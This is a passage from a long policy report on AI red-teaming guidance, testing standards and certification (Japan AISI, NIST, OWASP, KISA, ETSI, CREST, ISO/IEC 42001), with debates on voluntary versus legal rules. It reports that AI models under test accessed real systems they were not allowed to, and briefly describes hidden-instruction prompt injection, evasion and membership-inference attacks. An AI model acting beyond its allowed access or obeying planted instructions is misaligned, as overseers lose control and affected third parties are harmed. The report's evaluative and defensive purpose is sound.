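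The institute insists that the attack specialist be independent of the manager responsible for the system, but that manager writes the final report. A manager with a launch date to meet could describe a serious finding as minor without changing the red team's own report. A company can guard against this by sending both reports to senior management.

### Lists of attacks and places to look for them

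Red teams also need common names for what they find. Otherwise two reports may describe the same attack in different words, and a buyer may count it twice. The US agency NIST provides such names in its AI 100-2 classification. The 2025 edition is titled *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (NIST, 2026, slides for a January workshop).

The classification separates generative systems, which produce text or images, from predictive ones, such as a program that recognises road signs. It then sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker may want to stop a system working, make it produce wrong results, extract private information or, with generative systems, use it for a forbidden purpose. The hidden instruction in a hospital's referral letter, for example, is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants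 it in material the system reads instead of typing it into the system. NIST's document contains no test procedure and does not cover who should test or what result is good enough.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide uses much of the same vocabulary and also describes attacks that predate chatbots. In an evasion attack, for example, someone alters a picture of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, but the program classifies it as a gibbon. A membership inference attack reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a bank trained its model on customers' transactions, the attack could expose who has taken out a loan.

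The institute considers it very difficult to find poisoned training data by red teaming unless the testers have statistical information about the data or already know of specific bad examples. A supplier's report that its red team found no poisoning therefore means little without a description of the data the team could see.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in January 2025. It divides the work by the part of the system under attack: the model, the implementation around it, the infrastructure, and the system's behaviour in use. For a pharmacy's chatbot, the testers might try to get the bare model to suggest dangerous doses, try to get past the filters, look for a way into the prescription database, and then watch whether customers act on wrong answers. This division prevents a team from spending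 all its time on prompts. The Japanese guide also points readers to another OWASP document, a list of ten common vulnerabilities in applications built on language models, as a source of ideas for scenarios.

### South Korea's security guide

In early July 2026, South Korea's science ministry and its internet security agency, KISA, published a manual with threat scenarios and practical responses. They also published a guide for people who set up and run AI security red teams, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026). The ministry explained that AI threats were increasingly hard to assess with conventional security frameworks. Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026) adds that the red-teaming guide sorts test targets into four layers.

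The Korean guide is for finding security vulnerabilities from an attacker's point of view, so it is narrower than the Japanese institute's guide, which covers seven subjects. A company could reasonably use both, giving the Korean guide to its security team and using the Japanese one for a test that also covers fairness and misinformation.

KISA is covering agents in a separate document, its *AI Security Guide*, first published in 2025. CNA's *South Korea to develop new security guidelines for autonomous AI agents* reports that KISA was revising the guide in September. The new version will have a checklist for companies that deploy agents and may include controls for AI that operates real-world devices and machinery.

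### Requirements for products and for testing firms

In January 2026, ETSI published EN 304 223, a security standard for AI models and systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, it has 13 principles across five phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Suppliers, operators and firms that integrate AI into other products can all use it.

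One of the 13 principles covers testing. It comes from a code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025 and offered to ETSI as the basis for a standard. The code requires developers to test every model and system before release, and operators to test before deployment. It uses "shall" for these requirements but only "should" for using independent testers with relevant skills. Developers should also pass their findings to operators. This would let a hospital that buys an AI assistant start its own testing from what the supplier had found.

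The British code has no pass mark and doesn't prescribe a method, so an operator could use the Japanese steps to meet the testing requirement in a standard developed from it.

CREST, an industry body that accredits security-testing firms, introduced new AI standards on 28 July 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* that they form an optional module for firms that use AI in their penetration tests. Buyers could easily misunderstand this accreditation, because it covers the firm's own use of AI, whatever kind of system the client wants tested, and a firm could have it without ever having tested a chatbot.

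There is clear demand for such a module. CREST reported in March that 69 per cent of security providers were already using AI in their daily services, and a client may well want to know whether a tester's AI tools handle its data properly. Firms that apply undergo an independent assessment, and CREST can use its complaints and disciplinary procedures against those that break the rules. No firm had the accreditation at launch, though CREST's chief executive expected the first within a month.

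CREST also uses the word "accreditation" for its own recognition of a testing firm, which is different from recognition by a national accreditation body. Buyers should check which kind a supplier means.

### When the test causes the incident

In the summer of 2026, AI models being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI accessed real computer systems that they were not supposed to. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers the US government, reports that the practices apply when agents act without instruction in ways that undermine the operator's rules or safeguards.

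The practices fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down undesired behaviour, confirm they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government. NIST and its partners adapted much of this from existing guidance on computer security incidents and drew on NIST's experience testing frontier models. Members of a NIST consortium who work on monitoring and containing agents commented on the text.

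Ordinary incident guidance is written for attacks by outsiders on an organisation's computers. In red-teaming, the organisation's own test can be the source of the attack, and the victim may be a company unaware of the test. NIST's invitation to a workshop on AI incidents describes the problem as a new class of incidents in which AI systems are both targets and sources of risk.

The Japanese guide covers part of this problem with its emergency contacts and stopping rules. It deals mainly with damage to the system under test and connected systems, and less with an agent that leaves the test altogether. A team that tests agents therefore also needs something like the American practices.

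Records also need to cover the test environment. An October 2026 commentary in SC Media asks buyers to consider whether an evaluator that discovers a setup error in its tests three months later could tell which customers' tests were affected. It recommends a dated record of each run that lists the version of the test environment, the network access the model actually had, the targets, and the settings of the model and its safeguards. It also recommends a contract that requires the evaluator to notify a customer of a serious fault in an environment the customer's test used, even if the fault was found during someone else's test.

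This would fill a gap in the Japanese approach to records, which concentrates on prompts, replies and evidence of success. Testers can use those records to repeat an attack, but may not be able to establish from them, months later, whether an environment believed to be isolated had an internet connection.

### Where the documents agree and conflict

The table compares five of the documents. All are voluntary, so "required" means an organisation must do it to follow the document.

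| Document | Who tests | What they test | What to record | Independence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute guide | Specialists from inside or outside the company, with experts in the field of use | The whole system around a language model | Logs, attack prompts, replies, evidence of success, reasons for each judgement | Required from the system's manager, but testers may work for the same company | None; the team defines a successful attack |
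| OWASP guide | A team with security and AI skills | Model, implementation, infrastructure and behaviour in use | Findings and an analysis after the test | Not required | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223, following the UK code | Developers before release, operators before deployment | AI models and systems | An audit trail of the system's design; developers should share test findings | Recommended | None |
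| CREST's AI module | Security-testing firms that use AI | Clients' computer systems | Evidence of how the firm manages its AI | Required for the assessment of the firm | For the firm only |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Developers of frontier AI | Their own models, in training and evaluation | Incidents, with notice to the government | Not required | None, but developers should confirm containment before agents resume |

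The documents on testing AI systems agree that a model can pass its supplier's tests and still be unsafe in a customer's product. The Japan AI Safety Institute is the most explicit, advising red teams to test the whole system even when the model comes from outside. This advice is one answer to the dispute over whether Part 7 should cover the model, the system or both. The Japanese and European texts also treat testing as continuing after release, which the fifth item in the scope of Part 7 also covers.

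None of these documents sets a pass mark for an AI system. This is sensible, since a failure rate that would be tolerable in a shop's chatbot could be disastrous in a hospital. But it means a supplier can follow any of them and still sell a system that fails often. A buyer who wants a limit on failures has to write it into the contract.

The guidance differs most on who should be told about a weakness. The Japanese institute wants the report strictly protected because attackers could use it. Under the UK code, developers share their findings with operators, while the American practices include reporting to the government and the SC Media commentary calls for notifying customers. Part 7 also has to address this, because its last phase includes sharing the lessons. One solution could be to send the full prompts only to those who can fix the fault, and a general description to everyone else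 who uses the same model.

The guidance documents also differ on how independent testers should be. The Japanese institute considers testers independent enough if they don't answer to the system's manager, while the British code favours independent testers but doesn't require them. Testers from inside the company know the system better and can start sooner. Outsiders have less reason to please the manager, but they still depend on the company for access, information and payment.

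The scope of Part 7 covers much of what is in the Japanese guide. Its risks and attack vectors correspond roughly to the guide's two kinds of scenario, and it covers the same work from planning to reporting. The scope doesn't mention testers' independence or qualifications, or incidents that a test causes outside the test environment. The drafters could still cover all three under planning, and after the summer of 2026 they have a good reason to include such incidents.

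## Five views on what voluntary standards can do for AI safety

People disagree about whether guidance without a pass mark can make AI safer. Officials in Singapore and Brussels think voluntary standards are useful, but for different purposes. Some testers think a standard for an immature method would do harm, and some campaigners object to how committees write standards. Several heads of AI companies now say that only law will be enough.

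### Shared methods and comparable results

Singapore's government makes the most optimistic case. Two of its agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Enterprise Singapore, proposed Part 8 of the ISO/IEC testing series, which covers text-to-text systems. Ler (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing* that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, opened the SC 42 meeting in April by calling standards "quiet infrastructure". Ng argued that they give governments, AI laboratories, companies, academics, citizens and workers a common language, which helps AI spread faster.

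The agencies argue that a common framework makes test results easier to reproduce and compare, that comparable results create assurance and trust, and that people can then adopt AI more safely.

The first step is the easiest to defend. Suppose a hospital asks two suppliers for red-team reports on their assistants, and one reports an attack success rate of 3 per cent, the other 12 per cent. The lower figure may mean a safer assistant, or it may mean easier attacks, fewer repetitions or a more lenient judge. If both suppliers followed the same method and reported the same details, the hospital could at least see whether the attacks, repetitions or judges differed.

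The proposal on BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence* adds a reason specific to generative AI. Its output is less bounded and predictable than that of other AI, so testers need different methods to assess it. Developers already cite red teaming in system cards, the reports they publish with new models, so buyers are reading the results before anyone has agreed how to produce them.

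Organizations can also learn from a standard how to test AI systems. A hospital that has never run a red-team test, for example, might not think to ask a pharmacist to judge the system's answers.

The later steps in the agencies' argument are weaker, since two suppliers can have comparable results that are both bad, and trust helps a buyer only if the system deserves it. Ng also wanted standards bodies to keep pace with AI, to be representative and inclusive, and to pay more attention to testing, but critics doubt they can manage these tasks.

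### Technical detail for broad laws

The European Commission values standards mainly for their role in law, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Since 1985, EU product laws have often stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write such standards for the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems, such as programs that sort job applications.

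The Act requires suppliers of these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Engineers also need to know what to measure, on which data, and what to write down. A parliament has neither the time nor the expertise to settle this for every product, and it would have to change the law whenever the methods improved. A committee of specialists can revise a standard more easily. A company may use a method other than the standard's, but it must then show for itself that it has met the law.

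Companies gain legal certainty from this arrangement, because those that follow a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal enjoy a presumption of conformity.

Singapore would judge a test method by whether two laboratories can compare their findings, while the Commission would judge a standard by whether it reliably meets the legal requirement it covers, so that a company and an inspector can agree on whether the company has complied. Part 7 on red teaming, whose scope mentions only guidance, looks better suited to Singapore's purpose, because an inspector needs requirements that a company can fail to meet.

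If standards bodies did not write the technical detail, someone else would have to. The AI Act allows the Commission to do so by issuing its own "common specifications". Few people on any side propose a law without technical detail, so the disagreement with Brussels is mostly about who should write it.

### Is red teaming ready for a standard?

In December 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and companies. CSET (2025) reported that the participants knew of no best practices for red teaming and that it was unclear what "breaking" a model means. Many people used "red teaming" interchangeably with capability elicitation, or testing a system to find out what it can do.

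These are an awkward basis for a standard, and the tools add to the difficulty. In a separate survey, CSET examined 23 resources for red-teaming and related tests. Eighteen could test a model directly, and five only assisted the testers, for example by writing prompts. More than half of the testing tools used an AI system to judge the replies. None explicitly provided for human scoring within the test, and their documentation did not guarantee that the AI judges were reliable.

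The survey's comparison with a bank shows why the choice of tools matters. A red team with lockpicks and rope will test the building, while one with personnel files will test whether a clerk can be talked into opening the vault. Each may miss weaknesses the other would find, so a standard that prescribed one set of tools would in effect have every bank tested against the same kind of burglar.

At worst, red teaming becomes a "ritual" in which a company gets credit for its plans, logs and reports however poor its attacks are. Feffer and Sinha (2024) gave an early version of this warning in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, after reviewing industry cases and the research literature. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that look protective without protecting anyone. They still thought red teaming could be valuable, and wrote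 a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

CSET recommends more standardisation, or at least a clearer statement of what an exercise measures, and would like NIST or a similar body to publish a list of best practices. Two of its suggestions could go straight into a technical document. A team measuring a model's safeguards could routinely test a copy without them as well, and compare the results to see what the safeguards achieve. It could also compare the prompts that defeat different versions of a model using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one piece of text into another.

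Practitioners may be closer to agreeing on what to report than on how to test. A poster that AI Village published for the DEF CON 34 hacker conference describes interviews with 17 AI red-teamers. Their testing methods depended on their organisations and the threats they had in mind. Their reporting was inconsistent, but they agreed on four dimensions that every report should cover. A committee could therefore standardise the report first and leave testers free to choose their attacks.

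### The 2014 protest against ISO 29119

The most forceful arguments that a testing standard could do harm came from software testers, who objected to ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the series with which Part 7 is supposed to align. The series' part on test processes first appeared in 2013. The tester James Christie gave a talk against the standard at the CAST 2014 conference, then wrote a blog post calling it dangerous to the testing community.

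According to InfoQ (2014), Christie's main complaint was that ISO had not even tried to get consensus from the whole profession. He said that testers who rejected the approach had been ignored and dismissed as irrelevant. He added that there could be little objection if the standard merely gave testers and their customers another option.

The protesters feared that a voluntary document would become compulsory in practice. Andrew Banks, a member of the British panel that followed the work, listed their objections in a blog post. The protesters expected employers to treat the standard as a mandatory skill, which would cost money and discourage experiments, and worried that testers could be blamed for failed projects.

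Christie's talk also introduced many testers to the term "rent-seeking", which the testing consultancy DevelopSense explained as using political means to obtain wealth without creating any. A standard can make this possible by creating a market for consulting, training and certification. People in the audience proposed a petition to show ISO that skilled testers had reached no consensus. Context-Driven Testing's *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119* made a similar charge against groups that sell simple, easily described processes. Such groups could profit even if the processes were ineffective, and could afford to dominate the committees.

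Another objection came from DevelopSense, which accepted standards for communication protocols and for physical things that have to fit together, but saw "no place for standardization of testing" where the work demands variation. This objection applies especially to red teaming, as the hospital's unplanned correction attack illustrates.

The petition had described the standards movement as driven by big business. Stuart Reid, who led the working group, replied on 8 September 2014 that seven editors did most of the work. He said six of them came from a government department, a charity, a university, two small testing consultancies and a medium-sized one, and the seventh was semi-retired. DevelopSense, which quotes the reply, objected that Reid had misread the petitioners.

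Reid's list weakens the claim that large companies ran the group. It is weaker evidence against the charge of rent-seeking, because three of the seven editors worked for testing consultancies, and small consultancies can also sell training in a standard.

Banks, in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections*, advised the protesters to work constructively through their national bodies. This was sound procedural advice, since ISO counts countries' votes, not signatures. It would have been less persuasive to testers who believed that the process had shut them out. A contributor to Satisfice, a website on testing, considered the argument circular because the consensus covered only those who already agreed on the important questions.

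The petition did not stop the standard. National bodies later reviewed the part on test processes and voted to keep it, although some wanted improvements. In its proposal for a new edition, on BSI's website, the committee describes the standard as widely used in industry, but the proposal is meant to support the committee's own project. The 2021 edition covers unscripted testing, which partly answers the objection about variation. Part 7 may also provoke less opposition if it contains only guidance, though Christie's followers would reply that customers can turn guidance into a requirement.

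### Private committees and public rules

Complaints about who writes a standard become more serious when the standard has legal force. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation that tracks lobbying in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman about the standards for the AI Act. It relied on two judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail (2016) and that these standards "form part of EU law" (2024). The organisation concluded that the drafting should meet the same tests of openness and accountability as other lawmaking.

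The campaigners had already tried to find out who was drafting the standards. In May 2025 they asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21, the European committee on AI, and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the affiliations. The campaigners could have asked it to reconsider but did not. They also say a few large companies dominate the work.

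The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contains the best argument for the campaigners' position. She argued that the committees will have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones, because the standards must help to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. She also observed that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way for a company to show that it complies with the law.

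A red-teaming rule could involve such a choice. Suppose a future standard allowed hidden instructions to succeed against a hospital's AI assistant in one attempt out of a hundred. That technical-looking number would determine how much risk patients bear so that hospitals can save time. Patients might reasonably want a say in it, or at least to know who chose it.

The Commission responds that it controls the start and end of the process. It writes the request, checks the finished standard against the law and decides whether to endorse it, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. Seven Commission officials also follow JTC 21 as observers. But the Commission considers the technical content the responsibility of the standards bodies, and says it is not allowed to interfere if a standard meets the law. This arrangement works only if technical content can be separated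 from political choices, because otherwise the committee's members are making some of those choices.

Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It does not ask the EU to give up standards, and many supporters of standards could accept these changes. The group's complaint applies only weakly to Part 7 now, because no law gives Part 7 legal effect, but it would apply in full if a legislature made following the document a condition for selling AI.

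### Binding duties and outside testing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, job candidates and customers favour it, and competitors copy it. Voluntary standards are supposed to spread in much the same way. Amodei still believes in the strategy but no longer thinks it is enough.

By June 2026 he was calling the existing voluntary disclosure framework inadequate. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, quotes him comparing advanced models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. In the same month Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results.

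*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. They cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on using AI to improve its successors, and a power to hold models back until safety catches up.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, summarises the testing principle in detail. Government agencies, or outside organisations licensed by the government, would test for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of human control and other risks to national security. Red teams would also attack the security around the company's secret methods and its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a model's release, and even its training or its use inside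 the company.

A company that follows a voluntary guide decides whether to test, who does the testing and what to do about a failure. Amodei would take away much of that control. Evaluators modeled on bank supervisors would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so they could check more than the company chose to show them.

His main reason is that voluntary rules bind only the companies that choose to follow them. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic has set itself an experimental wait of 14 days before it uses a new model for research on the capabilities of the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The law he proposes would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A company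 that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up, so it has a reason to keep the wait short.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm that they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new law.

Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, argues that more powerful models are harder to oversee and understand. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. The article contrasts this with the accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September, which relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors.

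Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency that enforces safety testing. They also describe, as a possible middle way, a proposal from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei and ban superintelligent AI.

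### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks argues that compulsory tests and evaluators are fixed costs that a large laboratory can spread over one family of models, but that they would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use.

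Sacks had already made a different objection in September. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He argued that they already had reason to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge legal claims and customers dislike unpredictable models. This amounts to a case for voluntary action, enforced by liability and the market.

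The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR, a testing organisation, receives money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The article also says that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

Amodei replies that the regulation he supports applies entirely or mostly to frontier companies, but his critics doubt this. Hot Air reprints the complaint that a draft law from Anthropic set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 computing operations in training. The largest current models use about 10^27, a hundred times as many, so the draft could cover models well behind the leaders. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. A higher threshold would protect small developers, but it could also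 exempt some smaller models that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain.

Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily depends on the two companies being the only ones at the frontier. But Hot Air also places a Chinese model slightly behind one of OpenAI's on one index. If the gap is that small, a voluntary slowdown by two American companies would let others catch up, though an American law would have the same weakness.

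People who want stricter rules also make the charge of capture. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes them as fearing that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the call for testing but notes that the major laboratories already test their models, often with outsiders, and doubts that the tests have real consequences.

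The testers' worry about ritual applies here too, with higher stakes. A method too immature for a voluntary standard is hardly ready for a government to use in deciding whether to block a model. Amodei's supporters can reply that waiting for a perfect test is also risky, and that evaluators inside a company would see much more than the result of one test.

### Where the views fit together

Most of these positions are compatible. Singapore's shared methods could supply the technical detail that the Commission needs, if the documents contained enough firm requirements. A government that made testing compulsory would have to tell its testers what to do, and could use a voluntary standard to do so. CSET wants both better methods and more standardisation. Corporate Europe Observatory's reforms would change how committees work without abolishing them.

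Some conflicts remain. Nobody can follow both Singapore and the protesters of 2014, at least where the protesters reject any standard for testing. Sacks and Amodei cannot both be right about whether liability and competition give companies enough reason to behave well. An official who accepts Westover and Sheffield's argument should also hesitate to rely on Amodei's tests. The positions part on five questions:

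1. Do firms, buyers and lawmakers rely on AI standards? Singapore and the Commission need them to, while Christie's supporters feared that customers would rely on a standard too much.
2. Does certification change what organisations do? Its supporters hope that it spreads good practice, and critics of rent-seeking expect it to sell training and paperwork.
3. Does a shared procedure make red-team results comparable? Singapore's case depends on it, but testers who improvise may get different results from the same procedure.
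4. What can a passed red-team test show about safety? Amodei's proposal would give this question legal consequences, since a government could block a model that failed.
5. Can standards committees work fast enough and represent those affected? Ng treats both as tasks for standards bodies, and Corporate Europe Observatory doubts that the present committees represent the public.

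## Do firms, buyers and lawmakers rely on AI standards?

A voluntary standard gains force when managers adopt it and pay an auditor to check their work, customers write it into contracts, insurers use it to decide whom to cover, or legislators reward firms that follow it. The AI standard firms have most visibly adopted is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems. No red-teaming standard has comparable uptake yet, partly because Part 7 of the ISO/IEC testing series is still a draft.

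### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has ten clauses. The first three cover preliminaries such as scope and definitions, and the other seven contain the requirements. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* compares this structure to that of ISO 27001, the older standard for information security. A company already certified to ISO 27001 will recognise much of it.

The company first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Three planning tasks matter most for safety. In the risk assessment, the company works out what could go wrong with its AI and how serious that would be. In the risk treatment, it chooses what to do about each risk. In the impact assessment, it considers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. The company repeats these tasks while its systems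 are in use, audits itself, reports the results to senior managers and corrects any problems.

An annex lists 38 controls, or measures for reducing risk, such as keeping event logs or recording where training data came from. The company compares its plans with this list and writes a "statement of applicability", listing the controls it uses and explaining why it left out any others. A firm that only buys AI can reasonably leave out controls on developing it. Two companies with the same certificate may therefore use quite different controls, and a buyer has to read the statement to find out which.

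The control closest to red teaming is 6.2.4, on verification and validation, which requires the company to define and document how it checks its AI systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, points out that the control doesn't prescribe any particular measures and that 42001 never mentions hallucinations, the made-up answers chatbots sometimes give. The supplier of a hospital's summarising assistant could meet this control by checking the accuracy of a thousand summaries, without testing how the assistant responds to an instruction hidden in a referral letter.

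NIST compared its own AI Risk Management Framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, matching each outcome in the framework to the corresponding parts of the standard. One outcome is that a company evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI, which would naturally involve red-team testing. NIST matched this outcome to seven parts of 42001, on subjects such as data, staff roles, policies and design documents. The control on verification and validation was not among them, although NIST matched it to a separate outcome on safety.

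A supplier's own risk assessment can still lead to red teaming. If the supplier lists hidden instructions as a serious risk and chooses red teaming to treat it, an auditor can ask for evidence that the tests took place. But the supplier decides whether to list the risk, which attacks to try and how many successful attacks to tolerate.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

Certifiers could audit companies against 42001 for about a year and a half before SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers doing these audits, in July 2025. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. According to ISO (2025), it ensures that certifiers have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI.

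Most of the difference concerns the competence of a certifier's staff. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that 42006 includes specific competence criteria for them because the market is new. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, identifies ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI poses unusual challenges. An auditor who can judge whether a factory handles complaints properly may still overlook an obvious gap in an AI risk assessment.

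These auditors examine the management system. They might ask to see a red-team report and check that the company acted on it, but ISO/IEC 42006 does not make them red-team testers.

BSI was the first certifier that the United Kingdom's accreditation service approved for ISO/IEC 42001, and it already had approval from the Dutch service. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* reports the news alongside fears of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells accredited certificates and gains if buyers avoid unaccredited ones, but buyers still have reason to check whether a certifier is accredited.

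### Who holds a certificate, and for what

Anthropic (2025) announced in January of that year that its AI management system had received 42001 certification from Schellman, a certifier approved by a US accreditation body. This was six months before 42006 came out, so the original audit could not have followed the finished standard. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for the certificate dated 21 October 2025.

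Other companies' certificates cover particular parts of their business. Microsoft's covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service through which customers can also use OpenAI's models (Enterprise AI World, *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*). IBM's covers the management system for its Granite language models (Gauthier and Leist, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*). Oracle's covers its portfolio of AI services (Menhinick and Faini, 2026, *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers (Oracle ISO/IEC 42001 Certification)*). All these descriptions come from the companies or closely follow their announcements.

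OpenAI's position is less clear. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), a page updated in late July, lists which products independent auditors have assessed and under which frameworks. For business products it lists ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, ISO/IEC 27701 on privacy, and SOC 2, an American audit of security and related controls. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* adds two standards for cloud services. Neither page lists 42001. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models therefore has a 42001 certificate while these pages list none for OpenAI's own service, but this difference doesn't indicate how the same model behaves on either one.

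A certificate's scope can be narrow. The one that Auditdata, a Copenhagen company, received in April 2026 covers its use of AI to support software development, operations and product improvement, its consulting and its internal processes. The certificate states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products" (Auditdata, 2026). A clinic that bought Auditdata's software could easily think the certificate meant that somebody had tested the software.

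The public registers do not show how many certificates exist in total, because IAF CertSearch excludes unaccredited certificates and the Cloud Security Alliance lists only companies that choose to appear. Any total would also count a company that uses AI to write code the same as one that trains a frontier model.

### What developers cite for red teaming

Safety documents are a better place than certificates to look for reliance on testing standards. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and European law. OpenAI describes its approach to frontier risks as "informed by" standards including ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

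OpenAI makes firmer claims about ordinary information security. It describes its security programme as "aligned with" four ISO standards, and it uses ISO 27001 certification and outside audits to validate its controls. An outsider can compare this claim with a certificate and a list of products, but it is hard to think of any evidence they could find to disprove a claim to be "informed by" a standard.

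In its framework, OpenAI uses red teaming by human experts as additional evidence when it judges whether a model has become more dangerous, and it also uses red teaming to check its security controls. The framework cites no ISO/IEC document in either place. Part 7 of the AI testing series was not available to cite, but Part 2 and the 29119 series were. Other developers may make more use of standards, but OpenAI is a fair test case because it takes part in SC 42 and publicly favours standards.

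OpenAI says international standards need translating before anyone can test against them. It helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, to write specifications that turn standards into practical assessment criteria. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes this as a missing layer that would let third parties check whether a company conforms. For outside evaluations, OpenAI refers to its own playbook, under which evaluators should disclose which system they tested, which tools it could use, how they tried to bring out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. The drafters of Part 7 could use a similar list for their section on reporting.

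Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how it meets the Californian law and other regulation, while its separate Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic describes much of the compliance framework as an evolution of practices it has followed since 2023. It first published the scaling policy in September 2023, three months before ISO/IEC published 42001, so where the company's practices match the standard, the standard may not be the reason.

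### Buyers and insurers

The strongest evidence on buyers comes from cloud security. Texas state agencies must generally choose cloud services with TX-RAMP certification, and the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) covers Claude for Enterprise, Anthropic's assistant for organisations. OpenAI lists the same certification for two products for government customers, along with authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal programme. Both programmes draw on NIST's catalogue of security controls. Suppliers seek these approvals because they can lose sales without them.

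Neither programme gives much information about whether a chatbot will recommend a dangerous dose, because both are about protecting the service and the customer's data. Examples of public buyers who require ISO/IEC 42001 or a particular red-teaming method are much harder to find.

Private contracts are mostly confidential, but one could turn guidance into an obligation. A hospital might require its supplier to "carry out all the recommendations" in a Technical Specification. Every "should" in the document would then become a "shall" for that supplier, which is what the 2014 protesters feared. A careful contract would cite the edition, because the committee may revise the text, and would state who decides when a recommendation doesn't apply. If the hospital requires a 42001 certificate, it also needs to specify that the certificate must cover the unit that makes the assistant, because the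 supplier could otherwise present one for its consulting business.

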